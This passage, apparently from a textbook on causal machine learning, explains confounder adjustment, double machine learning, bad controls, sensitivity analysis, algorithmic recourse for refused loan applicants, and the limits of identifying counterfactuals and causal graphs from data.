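With real data, we have to judge whether the condition holds. Zhao and Hastie look at house prices in 506 areas around Boston and ask whether air pollution lowers them. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those features block every back-door path. Three machine-learning methods give broadly similar curves, in which prices barely change until nitrogen oxides reach a fairly high level and then drop. This agreement doesn't test the assumptions, because all three curves depend on them, and Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

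In their data, homes far from the main employment centres tend to cost more, but the model predicts higher prices closer to the centres when it holds the other features fixed. Zhao and Hastie suggest that problems such as crime may lower prices in central areas, while people will pay more for a central house if everything else is equal. The model's curves show the second pattern, but someone who wants to know the overall effect of location needs the first.

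### Double machine learning

Since the company has recorded both causes of ad spend, it can do better than the renewal model without collecting anything new. Double machine learning is one way to do this. It assumes that

renewal = θ × ad spend + g(other features) + noise,
ad spend = m(other features) + noise,

where θ is the effect we want, and g and m can be complicated functions. The procedure has three steps:

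1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the other features.
2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same features, without ad spend.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and fit a line that relates the leftover renewal to the leftover ad spend. The slope of the line is the estimate of θ.

If advertising works, customers who received more ad spending than their other features predict should also renew more often than those features predict. This comparison requires ad spending to vary in ways those features don't predict, which it does here because of the random number between 0.90 and 0.99.

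The separate model of ad spend protects against the earlier mistake. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) explain in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* that a penalised model of the outcome alone tends to drop features that are only weakly related to the outcome, even if they are strongly related to the action. Leaving out such a confounder can bias the estimate badly, but step 1 brings it back in.

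The method works for ad spend. Dillon and colleagues adjust for all seven other features and find no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). A high p-value alone would not prove that advertising has no effect, since a small or noisy dataset can also produce one, but the simulation's equations set the effect to zero.

The same procedure fails for discounts, estimating a large negative effect when the true effect is small and positive. The variation in discounts that remains after adjustment still depends on product need, because usage and reported bugs measure need only imperfectly.

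The size of this bias can be calculated from the published equations. A customer whose discount is ten percentage points larger has, on average, a product need about 0.65 lower. Multiplying by 0.18 gives an index about 0.12 lower, while the larger discount itself raises the index by 0.005. This is a simple straight-line comparison that adjusts for nothing, and adjusting for the recorded features would remove some of the gap. The unadjusted estimate has the wrong sign even though about two-thirds of the variation in discounts comes from a random draw.

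The company could solve this by assigning some discounts at random. If that is impossible, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial randomness. One source is an instrumental variable, which makes people more likely to receive a treatment without otherwise affecting the outcome, such as an email to randomly chosen customers about a new feature. If a discount were available only to customers with revenue above $5,000 a month, the company could also compare customers just above and just below that threshold. Each of these designs needs its own assumptions, but none requires the company to measure product need.

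### Is it safer to control for a doubtful variable?

Analysts often don't know whether a feature is a confounder or an effect of the action. Dillon and colleagues say that controlling for it is generally safer, because controlling for the wrong feature tends to hide or split up a real effect, whereas leaving out a confounder tends to make an effect appear where none exists.

In the subscription example, adjusting for interactions hides part of the benefit of sales calls, and failing to adjust for usage makes advertising look useful. The long list of controls for ad spend does no harm, although only usage and the last upgrade are needed. But *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) collects small graphs in which an unnecessary control creates a false effect or makes an existing bias worse.

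Cinelli and colleagues give the example of testing whether one person's civic engagement encourages another's. An analyst might compare only pairs of friends. Suppose that altruistic people are more engaged and also more likely to befriend each other. Friendship is then a collider, and comparing only friends creates a correlation between the two people's engagement even if neither influences the other. The familiar advice to control for anything that precedes the treatment would not have prevented this, because the friendship came before the engagement. This pattern is called M-bias, after the shape of its graph.

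Their formula for linear models gives the size of the problem. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the true effect is zero, and each of the four arrows in the M has strength 0.6, controlling for the collider produces a false effect of

−0.6⁴ / (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ −0.15.

When every arrow has a strength of 0.3, the false effect is only −0.008. M-bias can therefore create a false effect, but a large one requires strong links along the whole path.

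Bias amplification seems more worrying for the subscription company. Suppose the random part of each discount reflects which salesperson a customer happened to get, and the company records how generous each salesperson is. Generosity predicts discounts very well, so a cautious analyst would add it to the controls. That removes the harmless random variation and leaves only the variation due to product need. In the straight-line comparison, a discount ten points larger now goes with an index about 0.35 lower, instead of 0.12 lower, so the control nearly triples the bias. Generosity would be very useful as an instrumental variable instead, because comparing the customers of generous and stingy salespeople would give the right answer.

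Controlling for an effect of the action can reverse a finding. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. A plausible explanation is that when a non-smoker's baby is very small, the cause must be something other than smoking, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, which may be more dangerous. Someone who adjusted for birth weight as a precaution could conclude that smoking protects small babies.

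Some effects of an action, however, are harmless to control for. Ad spend is an effect of the last upgrade, so the upgrade fails the back-door condition in the table above. But ad spend does not lead to renewal, and the model also includes usage, so adjusting for ad spend would not bias the estimate for upgrades if the company had enough data. The back-door condition is sufficient for a correct estimate but not always necessary.

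Hünermund and colleagues show that automatic selection can choose controls that bias the estimates. They simulate 1,000 cases with 100 candidate controls, of which ten are relevant, and repeat this 10,000 times. When the ten are confounders, double machine learning finds them and does much better than a penalised regression on the outcome alone. When they are colliders in an M-shaped graph, double machine learning does worse than the penalised regression. It selects the colliders because they are strongly correlated with the treatment, and its estimates become badly biased. In real data on the gender wage gap, adding marital status to the candidates changes the estimates by a non-negligible amount, and marital status may depend on women's decisions about work.

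Controlling when in doubt is therefore reasonable for a variable that is likely to cause the outcome, but unwise for one that seems related only to the action. Cinelli and colleagues also recommend favoring controls close to the outcome, because these tend to make estimates more precise. Free software can use a graph to work out which sets of controls are valid, but the data alone cannot establish this. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) notes that analysts cannot directly test whether hidden confounders are absent or whether each control is suitable, and have to argue for both from knowledge of the subject.

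### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An analyst who suspects a hidden confounder but can't run an experiment can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong the confounder would have to be to overturn the result. The simplest version calculates the bias as in the discount example above, by multiplying the hidden variable's impact on the outcome (0.18 for each unit of product need) by its imbalance between people with more and less of the treatment (−0.65 for ten points of discount). In practice both numbers are unknown, and they are hard to guess for a variable like product need, which has no natural unit.

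Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, replace them with percentages. Let R²_D be the share of the variation in the treatment that the hidden variable explains, after accounting for the recorded controls. Let R²_Y be the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains, after accounting for the controls and the treatment. For a linear regression, the size of the bias is

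|bias| = standard error × √(df × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)),

where df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of cases minus the number of coefficients in the regression. Standard software reports both the standard error and df, so the analyst only has to consider the two shares.

The example comes from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government forces and militias attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. People who were physically harmed in the attacks later scored 0.097 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 measuring favourable attitudes to peace (standard error 0.023, 783 degrees of freedom). This estimate comes from a regression that compares people within the same village and adjusts for gender and other features. A sceptic might argue that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be harmed and already had different attitudes.

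How bad could that be? Within villages, gender was probably the most important visible characteristic in the attacks, because the militias targeted women for sexual violence. A hidden variable as strong as gender would have R²_D = 1% and R²_Y = 12%. The formula gives

0.023 × √(783 × 0.12 × 0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.022,

which would reduce the estimate from 0.097 to about 0.075. A variable three times as strong would leave about a third of the original effect, which would no longer be statistically significant.

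Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a single number, the robustness value. It is the share of both treatment and outcome that a hidden variable would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f = |t| / √df,

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. For Darfur, t is 4.18, so f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. A hidden variable that explains less than 13.9% of each cannot eliminate the effect. To make it statistically insignificant at the usual 5% level, 7.6% of each would be enough.

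For the same t, the robustness value falls as the sample grows, which matters for companies with large datasets. If a regression on about 10,000 customers also gave a t of 4.18, f would be only 0.042 and the robustness value would fall to about 4%. The two results would look equally significant, but a much weaker hidden cause could explain the second.

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to double machine learning. Its bound on the bias has a similar form and grows as the recorded features explain more of the treatment, because less variation is left for estimating the effect. For example, usage and upgrades explain almost all the variation in ad spend, so even a weak hidden confounder, had there been one, could have caused a large bias.

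The hard part is deciding how strong a hidden variable could plausibly be. Comparing it with a recorded variable makes sense in Darfur, where there is an argument for why gender mattered so much. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) may help in choosing a comparison, since it uses Shapley values to show how much each recorded feature contributes to confounding, but it covers only measured features. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) points out that earlier methods of this kind can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the controls are correlated with the hidden variable, as monthly usage is with product need.

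Product need, a hidden cause of renewal, has a much stronger effect than monthly usage. An increase of one standard deviation in product need raises the index by about 0.18, while the same increase in usage raises it by less than 0.02. An analyst might well make the serious mistake of assuming that no hidden cause is stronger than usage, because usage looks like the best available measure of how much people value the product.

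## A refused loan: turning what-if answers into advice

The subscription company wanted to know what works on average across thousands of customers, but someone refused a loan needs to know what to do in their own case. Researchers use the term "recourse" for the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. Counterfactual explanations can suggest such actions, but the smallest change to a record may not be the easiest one for a person to make, and making it may change other features too.

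### One applicant, two calculations

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender's model approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000.

The applicant scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. If we change only one feature, either the salary has to rise to 100,000 or the savings to 30,000.

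But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so savings = 0.3 × salary + noise. A raise of 10,000 therefore also adds 3,000 to savings, and the score becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds one point directly and 1.5 points through savings. An adviser who changed only the salary when calculating the score would recommend a raise two and a half times as large as necessary.

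The two calculations solve different optimisation problems. In the table, x is the applicant's record and h is the model's decision.

| | Smallest edit | Cheapest intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | A change δ to the recorded features | A set of actions A, each of which sets a feature from outside |
| Minimise | cost(δ) | cost(A) |
| Subject to | h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) | h(x_A) ≠ h(x) |
| New record | x + δ, where all other features keep their values | x_A, where the effects of the actions change too |
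| Solution here | Savings + 5,000 | Salary + 10,000 |

Both problems can also rule out impossible actions, such as becoming younger, and implausible records. Karimi and colleagues call the second problem recourse through minimal interventions.

The solutions depend on how we measure the difficulty of a change. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range in the data. By this measure, adding 5,000 in savings is about twice as hard as adding 10,000 in salary, because savings vary much less than salaries. An applicant whose parents can help might find the savings easier. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people pairs of ways to get a refused loan approved. Participants preferred the option closer to the original record in only about 64% of cases, compared with 50% expected by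 chance. In a second study with 41 people, a model that accounted for how hard each person found each change, and how far they would change a feature, predicted 84% of choices. An adviser can use a causal graph to work out what an action leads to, but needs to ask the applicant how hard it would be.

### Abduction, action and prediction

The figure of 28,000 in savings is an individual counterfactual, because it describes this applicant rather than the average person who earns 85,000. Pearl's method for calculating it has three steps:

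1. **Abduction.** Use the record to work out the noise terms. A salary of 75,000 predicts savings of 22,500, but the applicant has 25,000, so the noise term is 2,500. It stands for whatever else affects this person's savings, such as frugal habits or an old gift.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for salary with salary = 85,000, and leave the equation for savings as it was.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate the other features with the noise from the first step. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

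If we skipped abduction, we would predict average savings of 25,500 and a score of 212,500, and wrongly conclude that the raise was too small.

The result also depends on how we represent a change in the action step. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of 5,000 and a gift of 2,500. The raise increases savings by 1,500 and the gift adds 2,500, so savings reach 29,000 and the score is 225,000, which is just enough. But if we represent the gift as do(savings = 27,500), we cut the arrow from salary to savings, so the raise no longer increases savings and the score is only 217,500. Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow additive interventions, which add to a feature and leave its incoming arrows in place.

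The equations also don't show how long a change takes. On the day of the raise, the applicant earns 85,000 but still has only 25,000 in the bank, so the model would refuse the loan again. If the applicant saves 30% of the extra salary, it takes a year to save the missing 3,000.

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that earlier methods keep a person's noise terms fixed, whereas someone who tries again faces new circumstances. In their example, a student fails an exam with a score of 0 when the pass mark is 1, and attending office hours adds 1 point. If nothing else changed, office hours would guarantee a pass. But the score also depends on ability, which stays the same, and on stress and sleep, which vary between attempts. With this variation included, the chance of passing is only 50%.

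The loan applicant has the same problem, because the advice leads to a score exactly on the threshold. In Karimi and colleagues' simulation, the noise in savings has a standard deviation of 2,500. If we drew this applicant's noise again, a salary of 85,000 would lead to approval only about 16% of the time, and an even chance would require 90,000. Some of the noise probably persists, so the true chance of approval at 85,000 lies between 16% and 100%. Data on the same people before and after they act can help show how much persists, and Plečko and colleagues develop methods that use such data.

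### Why independent edits cost too much or fail

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the edited features produces the edited record, in general, only if those features have no effects on other features. The features the person acts on take their new values. Features that are not effects of these keep their old values, because their causes and noise are unchanged. But a feature downstream of an action will usually change too, because one of its causes has changed. The person then ends up with a different record from the one the explanation described, and the model might not approve it.

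In the loan example, savings have no effect on salary, so adding 5,000 to savings works as advice. Raising the salary to 100,000 also works, but savings would rise to 32,500 and the score to 262,500, far more than the applicant needs. To match the edited record exactly, the applicant would have to earn 100,000 and spend all the extra money.

A minimal intervention never costs more than an action taken from an explanation, if that action works, because the search for the minimal intervention includes that action and selects the option with the lowest cost. This holds only if the causal model is right and cost is measured in the same way for both.

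Side effects can also work against the person. Plečko and colleagues consider a lender that approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If spending is held fixed, the advice would be to raise income by 0.5. But if spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the gap grows by only 1 − α per unit, and the applicant needs a rise of 0.5 / (1 − α). When α is 0.8, that is 2.5 units, five times the original advice. When α is 1 or more, no rise in income is enough.

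Karimi and colleagues also try their method on German credit records. The model classifies one 32-year-old man, who wants to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, as risky. The smallest edit changes only his age, which amounts to advising him to wait six years. The smallest intervention is to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortens the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 refused applicants, advice based on edits required on average 39% more effort than minimal interventions with one type of model and 65% more with another. But the researchers drew the graph themselves and fitted linear equations to it, so these figures measure the effort saved only if that causal model is right, and they don't establish whether anyone would get the loan.

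### Getting approved and repaying

A lender wants borrowers who will repay, but an action can win approval without making repayment more likely. Suppose the applicant borrows 5,000 from relatives and deposits it. This raises their recorded savings to 30,000 and the model approves the loan, although the applicant now has another debt and is probably less able to repay. Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as a way to raise a bank balance. Their causal model includes the features and the predictive model's decision but not repayment, so their method can't detect this problem.

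*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. In one example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Taking cough drops may hide a symptom and get a visitor in without making them any less infectious, while vaccination lowers the actual risk.

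Their method adds the real outcome Y to the causal graph and changes the condition in the optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x) ≥ γ,

where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying, and γ is the confidence the applicant wants. Only actions on causes of the outcome can raise this probability, so the method never recommends cough drops. With a full structural causal model, it can calculate the probability for the individual. With only a graph and no hidden confounders, it uses the average for people who share the features that the action does not affect.

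Improvement usually brings acceptance too, provided that the model's average score after the action equals the true chance of a good outcome. Let t be the score needed for approval and η the chance of approval. People who get approved score at most 1 and the rest at most t, so the average score γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of approval is at least 90%.

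König and colleagues test this on four simulated systems where they know every true effect. In the three systems where some features were effects of the outcome, ordinary counterfactual explanations and Karimi and colleagues' method almost never improved the outcome. For a model that predicts programming skill, both methods recommended only changes to people's profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as adding more commits (recorded changes to code). The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience, which helped but took more effort. In the fourth system, where every feature was a cause, Karimi and colleagues' method improved the outcome for only about half of the people, because its target was a score of 0.5.

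Even if commits are enough to get the interview, an applicant has reason to care whether the advice also makes them better qualified. König and colleagues argue that a company that promises to honour advice aimed only at acceptance binds itself to wrong decisions, while an applicant without such a promise may find that the company has replaced the model. In their experiments, other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data, mostly rejected people who had followed this advice. They add that gaming a model can be justified if the model does something morally questionable. Someone who wants to contest a decision also needs to know what the model used, even if it is something they can't change, such as country of origin.

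### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that rejects some applicants, advises them, and later refits its model on a mixture of old records and records of people who acted on the advice. The paper calls a recourse method performatively valid if, whatever the proportions of the mixture, the refitted model still accepts everyone who has done enough to be accepted by the original.

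The advice is safe if, once we know a person's new features, knowing what they were advised to do would not help to predict the outcome. In that case the refitted model has nothing new to learn about the people it used to accept. König and colleagues trace the paths in the causal graph to see when this can fail. Their theorem states that, without hidden confounders, there are only two possible sources of trouble:

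- The advice changes an effect of the outcome.
- The original decision or the advice depends on an effect of the outcome.

GitHub commits illustrate the first. They are normally an effect of programming skill, but if many applicants use software to generate them, commits no longer indicate skill, and the refitted model will give them less weight. In the graph, the number of commits has become a collider, a common effect of skill and advice.

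The same thing happens with psychiatric patients who apply to spend a day outside. The hospital uses a model to predict the risk of self-harm from a general risk score and a quick examination of the patient's mood. If rejected patients learn to give better answers in the examination, the examination becomes less informative. The hospital then refits the model, which gives more weight to the general score, and rejects them again if that score is unfavourable.

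The second source is less obvious because it can spoil advice even when the advice is to change a real cause. König and colleagues construct a case in which half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those with a degree are qualified. Among people without a degree, GitHub activity reveals exactly who is qualified. The model accepts everyone with a degree and rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. If these applicants all get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified, because the model had already picked out the people with little aptitude for working on their own. When these applicants make up 20% of the new data, the share of degree-holders who are qualified falls to about 43%, and the refitted model rejects them all.

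Part of the problem is that the advice relies on an average. If all applicants had a degree, 55% would be qualified, but an adviser who calculated the chance for a rejected applicant would get 18% and probably wouldn't recommend getting a degree.

Improvement-focused advice, which recommends changing only causes of the outcome, remains valid in two broad situations. In the first, the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, as with a patient's mood from day to day. In the second, these influences stay the same but enter the equations in a simple way, for example by adding to or multiplying the effect of the known causes. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and Karimi and colleagues' method have no such guarantee, since both may recommend changing an effect of the outcome. A company could avoid both problems by leaving effects of the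 outcome out of the model and the advice, but its predictions might become much less accurate.

In the paper's experiments, a third of the new training data came from people who had followed advice. Acceptance did not fall for people who had followed improvement-focused advice in any setting, including some that the theory does not cover. In a setting based on real college admissions data, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed the other two kinds. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the results show what happens when the other methods recommend gaming, but not how often they do.

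### Advice from the wrong graph

All these methods need causal knowledge, and Karimi and colleagues name their reliance on the true causal model as their main limitation. Suppose the adviser is wrong and the loan applicant's savings would rise by only 10 cents for each extra dollar of salary. A salary of 85,000 would then give a score of only 215,000, and the applicant would need a salary of about 91,700. If savings did not respond at all, the applicant would need the full 100,000. That is more than the original equation requires, but it would be enough as long as a higher salary does not reduce savings.

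Most research on recourse has not dealt with uncertainty about the graph. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how advice changes both the features and the outcome, but it assumes a known causal model and leaves that uncertainty to future work. Even with the right graph, data cannot guarantee that an action will succeed for a particular person, so some methods look for actions with a high probability of success.

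*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse advice gets when several graphs fit the data equally well. In its opening example, a mortgage lender cannot tell from its data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder one that changes both savings and debt works under both.

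Such an action does not always exist. A person may be able to change only one feature when the model uses only another. If the arrow between the two could point either way, then under one of the graphs nothing the person does will affect the decision. Li and colleagues therefore compare a strict rule, which requires advice to work under every candidate graph, with a relaxed rule, which requires it to work under a chosen share of them. The table shows results for 1,000 refused cases in each simulated system.

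| System and rule | People who got advice | Advice that really worked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 features, all 6 graphs | 906 | 896 |
| 3 features, at least 80% of graphs | 925 | 882 |
| 20 features, all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| 20 features, at least 80% of graphs | 436 | 184 |
| Loan, all 4 graphs | 200 | 186 |
| Loan, at least half of 4 graphs | 225 | 191 |
| Loan, all 8 graphs | 19 | 17 |
| Loan, at least half of 8 graphs | 202 | 186 |

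With three features, the uncertainty does little harm. With 20 features, the relaxed rule gives advice to more people but helps fewer of them, and only 42% of its advice works. All 436 of these recommendations had passed a fresh check against the fitted causal models, so passing such a check is weak evidence that advice will work in the world. The relaxed rule lets an action fail under four of the 20 graphs, and one of those four may be the true one. The strict rule always includes the true graph in these simulations, but more than a quarter of its advice still fails. Errors in the equations, which Li and colleagues fitted to only 128 observations, probably cause these failures, since all the strict rule's advice worked in a separate test with known equations.

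The loan rows describe applicants who can't add to their savings directly. Going from four graphs to eight lets the arrow between income and savings point either way. If the arrow runs only from savings to income, a higher income brings no extra savings, and the strict rule then finds advice for only 19 people instead of 200. The additional graphs are all wrong, so the strict rule leaves almost everyone without advice because of a false possibility. The relaxed rule does much better here, with 186 successes.

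Li and colleagues also let the adviser give some graphs more weight than others, in a test with 500 refused cases and 20 features. If one graph has 80% of the weight and the rule requires advice to work under graphs holding 80% of the weight, advice only has to work under that graph. When the true graph had that weight, 236 people got advice and it worked for all of them. When the weight went to a wrong graph that exaggerated the effects of easy actions, 258 people got advice and it worked for 38. An adviser who only counted recommendations would therefore have preferred the wrong graph. The researchers chose that graph to be misleading, so an ordinary mistake may do less damage.

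## Two causal models that no data can tell apart

An adviser with the right graph and unlimited data can still be wrong about a particular person. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) construct two structural causal models that share a graph and make the same predictions for every observation and experiment, but give different answers about what would have happened to one person. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the earlier work on minimal interventions, which relied on knowing the true equations.

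### One person, two answers

The example has three variables, with arrows from X₁ to X₂ and from both of these to X₃. The noise terms U₁ and U₂ are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and U₃ is a whole number from 0 to K, all equally likely. If we take K = 9, U₃ is a random digit. Both models use the same first two equations:

X₁ = U₁,
X₂ = X₁ × (1 − U₂).

The third equation differs in one place.

| | X₃ in model A | X₃ in model B |
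|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ differ, and U₃ is above 0 | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₁ and X₂ differ, and U₃ is 0 | X₂ | X₂ |
| X₁ and X₂ are equal | U₃ | 9 − U₃ |

If U₃ is a random digit, then so is 9 − U₃, so the two models produce the same records. They also make the same predictions about any experiment that sets X₁, X₂ or both. Whenever X₁ and X₂ are equal, X₃ is a random digit in both models, and whenever they differ, X₃ follows the same rule in both.

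Suppose a person's record is (1, 0, 0). We can calculate what it would have been if X₁ had been 0 by following the same three steps as for the loan applicant.

1. **Abduction.** X₁ is 1, so U₁ is 1. X₂ is 0 even though X₁ is 1, so U₂ is 1. X₁ and X₂ differ, and X₃ has the value of X₂, so U₃ is 0.
2. **Action.** Set X₁ to 0.
3. **Prediction.** X₂ is 0 × (1 − 1) = 0. X₁ and X₂ are now equal, so X₃ is 0 in model A and 9 − 0 = 9 in model B.

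The answer is (0, 0, 0) in model A and (0, 0, 9) in model B, or more generally (0, 0, K) in model B. If a lender approves anyone whose X₃ is at least 5, then setting X₁ to 0 would certainly get this person rejected under model A and approved under model B. An experiment that set X₁ to 0 for thousands of people would find that half of them get approved, as both models predict.

The same construction works for the loan applicant who earned 75,000 and had 25,000 in savings, which was 2,500 more than the salary predicted. The earlier calculation carried this 2,500 over to the new salary. In a second model, the noise counts with the opposite sign above a salary of 80,000, so people who are thrifty on a modest salary become extravagant on a higher one, and vice versa. If the noise is symmetric around zero, both models give the same distribution of savings at each salary. Neither ordinary records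 nor an experiment that assigned salaries at random could distinguish them if each person was recorded only once. But in the second model, after a raise to 85,000, this applicant would have 25,500 − 2,500 = 23,000 in savings instead of 28,000. The score would be 200,000, well short of the 225,000 needed. Few people would believe in such a reversal, but they would be relying on what they know about people and money, because the data fit both models equally well.

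Karimi and colleagues conclude that if an action affects other features, an adviser generally cannot guarantee that it will work without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount and type of data. This result does not apply to paying 5,000 into savings, because nothing else changes and the adviser only has to rerun the lender's model.

The result holds only "in general". If the lender's model ignored X₃, for example, models A and B would lead to the same decision despite their disagreement. Even the true equations may not be enough for a guarantee. A record of (1, 0, 1) shows only that U₃ is above 0. Under model A, X₃ could then become anything from 1 to 9, and the lender would approve five of those nine values. The result concerns guarantees, so it does not rule out advice that works 95% of the time.

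### From records to graphs

In the example, the graph is given. An adviser who has only ordinary records must first infer it, and those records can usually narrow it down only to a set of candidates.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a three-variable example that can be pictured as a whispered message. Ann flips a coin to choose "yes" or "no" and whispers it to Ben, who whispers what he heard to Cal. Each listener mishears one time in ten. Someone then records what each person believes the message was. Ann and Cal agree 82% of the time, because either both listeners hear correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both mishear and the errors cancel (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). If the message had started with Cal and travelled through Ben to Ann, the records would look the same.

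But if we tell Ann "yes", Cal will believe "yes" 82% of the time if the message travels from Ann to Cal, and 50% of the time if it travels from Cal to Ann. A model that predicts Cal's belief from Ann's would give 82% in both cases.

Both graphs imply that Ann's and Cal's beliefs are unrelated once we know Ben's, and they imply no other independence, so they are Markov equivalent. A third graph, in which Ben hears the coin flip and tells both Ann and Cal, is also equivalent to them. If Ann and Cal instead each flipped a coin and told Ben, their beliefs would be unrelated until we looked at Ben's, because Ben would be a collider. We can use records of their beliefs to tell this graph from the other three. In general, two graphs are Markov equivalent if they directly connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected.

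In a farm example from Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), the season affects how long a sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both of these affect how slippery the pavement is. Reversing all four arrows changes the independences, although *Causal Machine Learning* states that it leaves them unchanged. In the original graph, sprinkler and rain are independent within a season, but become related once we also know how slippery the pavement is. In the reversed graph, the season is the collider, so sprinkler and rain are independent given slipperiness and become related once we also know the season. The farm's records could therefore tell these two graphs apart, but they could not rule out a graph that reverses only the arrow from season to sprinkler. We can reject that graph because we know from other sources that sprinklers don't change the season.

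The PC algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, searches for a graph by testing independences. On the farm it would work as follows:

1. Connect all six pairs of variables.
2. Disconnect any pair that turns out to be unrelated, first with nothing held fixed, then with one other variable fixed, then with two. Sprinkler and rain are unrelated within a season. Season and slipperiness are unrelated for a given amount of sprinkling and rain. Four connections remain.
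3. Look for colliders. Sprinkler and rain both connect to slipperiness but not to each other, and holding slipperiness fixed was not what made them unrelated. Both arrows must therefore point to slipperiness.
4. Add any further arrows needed to avoid a new collider or a cycle. Here there are none.

The two connections to the season have no direction, so the result represents three graphs. The season may affect both sprinkler and rain, or it may lie in the middle of a chain that runs between them in either direction. Stronger assumptions about the form of the equations can sometimes determine a direction when independences cannot.

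The algorithm needs accurate tests and records of every common cause. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none arises because effects happen to cancel. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case where faithfulness fails, using four equally common types of patient. Two types survive with or without the treatment, and one of these takes it. The third type takes the treatment and dies either way. The fourth would survive only with the treatment but never takes it. The survival rate is therefore 50% both among patients who take the treatment and among those who don't, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would leave out the arrow from treatment to survival. Yet treating everyone would raise survival from 50% to 75%.

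An exact balance like this is unlikely to arise by chance, and researchers often regard faithfulness as a mild assumption. But with a limited number of records, even an approximate balance can make a test give the wrong result.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In the message game, the effect of an intervention can't be determined from records alone, and in models A and B, what would have happened to an individual can't be determined even from experiments. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues implies that both failures are typical. The theorem concerns three layers of questions, which are about observations, interventions and individual counterfactuals, from lowest to highest. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the true model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The theorem is that for almost all structural causal models,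 no layer collapses. "Almost all" means that if we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

The qualification is needed only for the step from experiments to individuals. There are no exceptions for the step from observations to interventions, because for every model there is another that produces the same observational data but gives a different result for some intervention.

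One exception at the higher step is a system whose outcome always copies the action, with no noise, so an experiment reveals everything about every case. Such systems have probability zero under the theorem, but engineers build them on purpose, and a working light switch nearly qualifies. The theorem shows only that some questions in each layer stay open. A particular question may still be answerable, and a graph may still make it possible to work out the effect of an action from records, as in back-door adjustment.

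In the simplest example, a patient called S took a treatment and died. A trial finds that half of all patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing, in which case S would have died anyway. Or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, in which case S would certainly have lived without it. The trial results are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether S would have lived without the treatment.

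Some questions about what would have happened can be answered from data. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives a complete procedure for identifying them, given a graph and the results of all possible experiments. For an action that people either take or don't, we can always work out from such data how those who didn't take it would have fared on average if they had.

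The drug that seemed to help patients but harmed most of them shows how this works. In the records, 29% of patients took the drug and 74% of those survived, so 21.5% of all patients took it and survived. A trial would show that 25% survive if everyone takes it. The other 3.5% must come from the 71% who went without the drug, and 3.5 / 71 is about 5%. So only about 5% of the patients who went without it would have survived with it, compared with the 32% who did survive. This calculation uses only the records and the trial result, without any equations. But working out how many of that 5% actually died and how many lived is the same kind of question as the one about S.

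### Bounds

Data that can't determine a number may still limit it to a range. Suppose that in a trial, 70% of people succeed if they take some action and 40% succeed if they don't, and we want to know how many succeed only because of the action. Each person belongs to one of four types, depending on whether they would succeed with the action and whether they would succeed without it. From the trial we know only that the types who succeed with the action add up to 70% and the types who succeed without it add up to 40%. The table shows the two extreme ways to satisfy both totals.

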